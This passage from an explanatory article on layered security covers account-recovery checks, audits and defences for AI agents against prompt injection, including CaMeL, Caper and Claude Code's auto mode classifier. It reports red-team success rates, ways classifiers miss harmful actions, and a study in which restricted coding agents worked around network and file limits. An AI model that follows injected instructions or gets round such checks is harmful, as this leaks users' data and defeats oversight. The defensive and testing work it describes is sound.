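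A list of trusted sites would be simpler, but a link that begins on a trusted site may end on an attacker's, because many legitimate sites redirect visitors. A strict list would also produce enough warnings to cause approval fatigue. Safe Url reduces this fatigue but doesn't eliminate it, because users may still have to make the decision when an address is unfamiliar.

OpenAI says the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a page's web address, but doesn't guarantee that the page is truthful or free of harmful instructions.

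### Separating instructions from data

Safe Url can work without understanding the user's task. An agent that reads outside emails and then acts on them needs a broader safeguard. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the user's instructions from material an attacker could have written. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task.
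2. A second model reads the emails or web pages but has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those records against a security policy.

For the employee who asked for a summary of the week's correspondence with suppliers, the program would read the emails, have the second model summarise them and show the result. It would have no step for sending email, and an instruction hidden in a supplier's message couldn't add one, though it could still make the summary misleading. If the employee had also asked for replies, the program would include a sending step, and the policy would have to stop the confidential price list from going to an outsider.

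*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks worked because one agent passed untrusted text to another, which treated it as an instruction from its user. When the researchers made the agents pass such text through a separate data channel, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded.

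Most of the improvement came from the older models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, because stronger adaptive attacks have had some success against every frontier model tested. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so their results provide little evidence about the fourth step.

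CaMeL also makes agents less useful, reducing their success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, which suggests that the restrictions hinder better models less. Adding the separate data channel lowered those two models' success rate by less than one further point.

Strict checks on data can hurt performance even more. In *SPA* (2026), which tests a related design, such checks reduced successful attacks from four in 949 to none, but also lowered task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. That would be a poor tradeoff for routine office work, though it might be reasonable where one successful attack could be disastrous.

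The separation is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write a program in advance, with many branches for what the agent might find. This kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker can't add a new branch, but a deceptive page may still lead the agent down a harmful branch that the planner wrote for another situation. Data policies help less here, since a click can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file.

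### What happens after a refusal

Part of the cost of enforcement comes from what agents do when a check stops them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents with and without enforced limits on network access, files and system privileges. Under the strictest limits, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points and costs rose by 16% to 167%. The agents rarely gave up early. When the researchers examined 200 restricted runs on two tasks, they attributed almost all of the added cost to workarounds, such as rebuilding software that the agent couldn't download. The study didn't measure how much the limits improved security.

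Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible for any agent under the strictest limits. A company should look for such conflicts before it turns on enforcement, because people are more likely to remove a check that makes an ordinary job impossible.

*APPA* (2026) proposes that a failed check should give the agent a way to continue, such as completing a missing step or handling the untrusted material in an isolated subtask. Nikolaou and colleagues instead check the whole plan before anything runs. If a policy requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, their system can detect a plan with no approval step and return it for repair, so the company doesn't pay for a long task that would have failed near the end. The method may also reject some safe plans, because it checks paths the program might never take.

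### Deceived customers, stolen sessions and weak fallbacks

A genuine customer can pass every identity check while following a fraudster's instructions, for example to send a payment. NIST says authentication can do virtually nothing about customers who knowingly help an attacker. But a deceived customer may still benefit from a message stating what the action will do, or from a delay long enough to talk to someone else. Fixed limits reduce the loss whether the customer is complicit or deceived.

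Checks at login also fail if an attacker steals the session afterwards. A website normally keeps a customer logged in by storing a secret in their browser, and in many systems anyone who copies that secret can act as the customer. The company should therefore require fresh proof of identity at the moment of a sensitive action. That would stop the thief from changing the phone number, but not from reading whatever the customer could already see. NIST describes newer methods that tie a session to one device, which make a copied secret less useful.

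The same problem affects AI agents that act for a customer through an access token, a credential that may remain valid long after the customer logs out. NIST doesn't allow a service to treat the token alone as a sign that the customer is present. The company shouldn't treat it as evidence that the customer approved a new phone number either.

A weak fallback can undo most of the benefit of a strong check. If the 19 attackers blocked each day all turned to assisted recovery, and staff there refused only 22% of impostors, as the phone companies did in the SIM-swap experiment, about 15 would succeed. The company's net gain would fall from $36,000 a day to about $5,800.

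A notice and a waiting period help most at this point. If half of the real owners saw the notice and objected in time, the company would prevent about $14,800 in losses a day while delaying only the 59 honest customers in assisted recovery. That would be worthwhile unless the wait cost each of them more than about $250.

### People without a phone or documents

For some customers, the wait will do much more than $30 of harm, and others may have no way to recover their accounts at all. The 3% who fail will probably include a disproportionate number of people who share a phone, change numbers often, have no fixed address or lack identity documents, and the same person may fail repeatedly. At 59 a day, the company would lock people out about 21,700 times a year. If one in 20 of those lockouts were permanent, customers would lose about 1,100 accounts a year, a harm the $30 recovery cost doesn't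 include.

IDPro, a professional body for people who work in digital identity, gives Reddit as an example of a strict policy. A user who has lost their password, login devices and backup codes cannot recover the account. That may be acceptable for a discussion site but not for a service that holds someone's wages or medical records.

NIST's methods help some of these people. A saved code needs no phone, and a trusted friend can receive a code for someone who has neither a phone nor an email address. But paper codes are easy to lose without a secure home, not everyone has a friend they can trust with an account, and repeated identity proofing is useless to someone whose identity the provider never checked. The company could also verify people in person. Impostors can still deceive staff, but IDPro notes that large-scale attacks are much harder in person.

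## Choosing a combination of defences and testing it

A company can treat each request as the most serious kind it could plausibly be, audit requests at random, and verify requests regardless of their apparent stakes. These defences fail in different ways, so one can catch what another misses. But they also overlap, so if an identity check has already stopped most account takeovers, reviewing the same requests will catch little more.

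### The methods side by side

| | Worst-plausible-class pricing | Randomized audit | Stake-independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must know | What each action does, the average loss for each class, and which evidence a requester can't influence | Which actions the software completed, plus facts the escalation rule didn't use | Which types of action need a check, and what counts as proof |
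| Disguise it answers | Milder descriptions, and splitting if the system counts earlier steps | Any kind, if the auditor can recognise it | Milder descriptions and splitting, and a borrowed identity if the proof is hard to fake |
| Cost to honest users | Delay for anyone whose request could be serious | Loss of privacy for those in the sample | An extra step for everyone and a lockout for some |
| When it acts | Before the harm | Usually after | Before the harm |
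| How it fails | Reviewers approve harmful requests | One disastrous request falls outside the sample | An action is missing from the list, or the fallback is weak |

The next table gives each method's daily net gain for the invented company's 2,000 credential changes. It assumes the company holds each sampled change until an auditor checks it, since a later audit would prevent none of these losses.

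| Assumptions | Review every change | Check identity on every change | Audit 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, perfect reviewers and auditors | $32,000 | $36,000 | $3,200 |
| Reviewers and auditors catch only 22% | $800 | $36,000 | $80 |
| All blocked attackers try assisted recovery, where staff refuse 22% | $32,000 | $5,800 | $3,200 |
| Weak reviewers, auditors and recovery staff | $800 | $5,800 | $80 |
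| Each lockout costs $300 instead of $30 | $32,000 | $20,000 | $3,200 |
| One takeover attempt a day instead of 20 | −$6,000 | −$100 | −$600 |

Review by a perfect reviewer is better than the identity check if each lockout costs more than about $98, or if attackers can get around the check through assisted recovery. The second case assumes the company has good reviewers but bad recovery staff, which is an odd combination. If both are weak, the identity check is better.

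### What to add to an identity check

If the company checks identity on every credential change, about one takeover a day still gets through, along with roughly 1,920 honest changes. Reviewing every change that passes would cost almost $7,700 a day and prevent at most $2,000 in losses.

Reviewers are worth far more in assisted recovery. If all 19 blocked attackers go there, they join about 59 honest customers, so nearly one request in four is an attack and the average expected loss is about $490. Raising the share of impostors that staff refuse from 22% to 80% would prevent another $22,000 in losses a day. The company could spend up to $280 more on each of these 78 cases and still gain, which might pay for an in-person appointment.

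An audit of 10% of the changes that pass the check costs just under $800 a day and normally finds one takeover every ten days. That is poor value if the check always works. But if a software update disabled the check without anyone noticing, the company would lose an extra $38,000 a day, and the audit would have an 88% chance of examining a takeover on the first day. If the failure went undetected for six weeks, as the Instagram flaw did, it would cost about $1.6 million, which is more than the cost of five years of audits.

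### An order of work

1. **List actions by effect.** Include every route to each action.
2. **Put fixed checks on the irreversible actions.** Doing this early leaves fewer requests for people to judge.
3. **Price the ambiguous remainder conservatively.** Use the costliest class that independent evidence hasn't ruled out.
4. **Audit what passes.** The audits come last, but the company has to start logging completed actions at the beginning.

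A company that buys its agent from a supplier should also find out which protections are switched on. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for ten security mechanisms in each of 40 coding agent products. They confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 of the 400 possible cases, but in about half of those it was off until a user enabled it.

### Account recovery

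For account recovery, the list should include anything that changes who can access the account, such as a new password, phone number or passkey, or the removal of two-factor authentication. Because an intruder may read private messages, the company should treat all these changes as irreversible and require proof through a contact or device already on file.

Most of the remaining ambiguous cases are people who can't pass the check. For these, the company can notify the account's existing contacts, wait, and spend the extra money calculated above on a stronger check. Auditors then compare completed recoveries, including those that staff handled by hand, with the account's earlier contact details.

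### An agent that can send data outside a company

An agent can send data out in many ways, and the text of a command may not reveal them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another, because its effect depends on a file in the project. A list of safe-looking commands would therefore be unreliable.

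The Caper system does a trial run of each command in an isolated container and records what the command changes or tries to contact. The network has to be off during this run because Caper can't recall data that has already left the container. A separate model compares the record with the user's task, and if it blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. On 682 coding tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% for the best of six existing systems.

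Cutting off the network works well against leaks but also stops a lot of useful work. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of coding agents, network isolation reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but success at legitimate work fell by 24.5 percentage points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands avoided this drop, but agents could sometimes carry out a forbidden operation another way.

A compromise is to let the agent contact only approved destinations, using a list it can't edit. This also helps when 4,500 of the invented company's outgoing emails are sent after contact with both outside material and confidential files. Suppose 4,050 of them go to approved addresses and the leak is among the other 450. Reviewing those 450 costs $1,800 a day, or $4 each, and can prevent the $10,000 loss, which averages about $22 per email. The company should still audit some emails to approved addresses,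 because a criminal may have taken over a supplier's mailbox.

Some transfers should have no routine path. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to never approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. Anyone who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

An agent can also expose data without sending a file, by granting an outsider access to an account. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a fixed check that compares each such approval with a record of what the user authorised. The check admitted all 73 authorised runs and rejected all five approvals for the wrong account. But the researchers supplied a correct record. A company that extracts permissions from a user's free-form request will sometimes get them wrong, and the check will then enforce the mistake.

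The company also has to decide when to intervene. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a choice between stopping a risky change when an agent makes it and waiting until the agent runs or publishes it. Early intervention blocks more harmless work, while waiting leaves fewer chances to prevent harm. For data leaks, the company could let the agent draft a message but check the message and its destination before the agent sends it.

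### How to test the result

Fixed checks are the easiest part to test. Testers try every listed action through every route without proof, with proof for someone else's account, and after a manager has withdrawn permission. They also try amounts on either side of each limit. Any harmful request that gets through is a bug, so the only acceptable miss rate is zero.

Judgements by models and people need a statistical test with both harmful and harmless cases. Wu and colleagues paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. This exposed a problem that the dangerous tasks alone would have hidden:

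| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicted effects look best in the middle column, but the model also blocked most of the safe twins. The company could similarly pair each simulated takeover with an honest customer who sends the same message. If the rule can't separate the two, the company needs to give it better evidence, because a stricter threshold would only lock out more of the honest customers.

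Some cases have no clear right answer. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 proposed changes by an office agent were authorised, and they reached no yes-or-no majority on 28 of them. A company should settle such cases in its written policy before the test or report them separately. Otherwise, the miss rate will depend on who labelled them.

The company also needs fresh cases for the final test. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a rule on the same 100 simulated attacks, and every version has a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the version that scores best will typically miss only about five of those attacks, by luck. Choosing that version doesn't improve the company's protection, because it would still miss about ten of every 100 new attacks.

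Tuning can also produce real improvements that apply only to the attacks in the test set. Developers can detect this by testing the rule on a held-out set of attacks. If they study the failures on that set and change the rule in response, the set becomes another tuning set and they need a new held-out one.

Even an untouched test set can become too easy. When NIST's testers tried earlier agent-hijacking attacks on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it resisted them much better than its predecessor had. Attacks developed for the upgraded version succeeded far more often. The company should therefore have a red team (people who play the attacker) attack the current version and adapt to what they learn. The team should report how many attacks succeeded and how long each success took.

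### Red-team and independent results for auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode has had more public testing than most escalation rules. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot that inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic.

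On the held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the previous version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the previous version had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. The combined figure may slightly overstate the improvement because it includes attacks used for tuning. If the held-out miss rate also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have carried over to new attacks, though these came from the same testers.

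Anthropic also commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Forty-two attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode.

Two independent results were much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. In August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported success rates of 60% to 80% against Opus 5 in a small sample, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

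### Why the figures differ so much

The Trajectory Labs result depends heavily on the models themselves. Even with auto mode off and no permission checks, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the zero result shows that the whole system resisted these attacks but is weak evidence about the classifier. The OpenAI comparison is better evidence about review, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without Auto-review and 5.83% with it.

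In addition, Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the comparison, while wunderwuzzi set out to break the current configuration. The two results are therefore compatible, because an attacker who can study a particular system has a much better chance than one who reuses attacks made for another.

Repeating each of the 72 scenarios ten times makes the test look larger than it is, because a scenario that fails once will probably fail again. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If each scenario is counted only once, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed.

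The 81% figure comes from a study by Ji and colleagues of tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows edits to project files without it. Ji and colleagues describe these tasks as a different workload from the real actions on which Anthropic found a 17% miss rate, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

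Sending those edits to the classifier might not have helped much. It blocked 29.7% of the harmful actions it did examine and 31.9% of the harmless ones. This suggests it lacked the information to tell them apart, as people sometimes do when a request is ambiguous. Asking the user to specify the scope would probably help more than making the classifier stricter.

Companies' own figures can measure different things too. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's Auto-review denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. This figure is the share of harmful actions the reviewer stopped in three attack categories. The share fell to 90.2% when they included other categories, such as destructive deletions. Trajectory Labs instead counted attacks that succeeded against the whole agent, including any that never reached the reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly after that test,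 and it may perform differently.

None of these figures measures auto mode's miss rate on real traffic, and averaging them would be meaningless. The favourable results are evidence that the classifier is a useful layer of protection, but wunderwuzzi's result is enough reason not to make it the only barrier to an irreversible action.

### Acceptance criteria

The company should set its criteria before the test, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result. For account recovery at the invented company, they might be:

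| Test | Accept the system if |
|---|---|
| Every sensitive action, by every route, without valid proof | The software refuses every attempt |
| 300 held-out takeover attempts against the identity check | No more than 20 get through |
| An honest twin for each of those attempts | No more than nine fail the check |
| 100 planted impostors in assisted recovery | Staff refuse at least 80 |
| 100 planted takeovers in the audit sample | Auditors recognise at least 90 |
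| A practice emergency | Staff can switch off the affected action within an hour |

If no more than 20 of 300 attempts succeed, the company can be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than 10% of similar attempts. The limit of nine failures by honest users matches the 3% failure rate assumed in the cost calculation. If recovery staff refuse 80% of impostors, the identity check still gains the company about $28,000 a day, even if every blocked attacker tries again.

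For an agent that handles confidential data, each layer should also pass a test on its own. The network controls should still stop every transfer to an unapproved destination when the classifier is switched off. The classifier should still catch most attacks when a less resistant model takes the agent's place. Otherwise one strong layer may hide another's failure, as could have happened in the Trajectory Labs test.

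### Signs of failure in use

The most useful daily check compares the actions in the log with the classes that the escalation rule assigned. If all 20 attackers disguise their credential changes, every takeover appears as a mismatch. In practice, some mismatches would be honest mistakes, but software can list them all with almost no effort, and a reviewer can start with that list.

A rise in one class of routine request may mean that attackers have found a description that passes as routine. The company will notice the rise only if the classes are narrow. Twenty attacks among 98,000 other requests would be hidden, because chance alone could easily move the daily total by 300. In a class that averages 100 requests a day, chance typically moves the total by about 10, so an extra 20 would stand out, especially if the rise lasted several days.

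Trębacz and colleagues also monitor how often requests reach Auto-review, how many it approves, and how often users override it. A sudden fall in escalations could mean that attackers have learned to avoid the rule or that an update has broken it. More overrides could mean that people find the rule too strict and are starting to work around it. Other warning signs include faster reviews, a lower catch rate on planted attacks, and more owners replying that they didn't request a change.

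The company should decide in advance how to respond to each sign. A single confirmed bypass of a fixed check is enough to justify switching off the affected action and searching the logs for similar cases. A gradual change in a review statistic may justify only a larger audit. The company should rerun the acceptance tests with fresh held-out cases whenever there is a new tool, a new route to an existing action or a model update.
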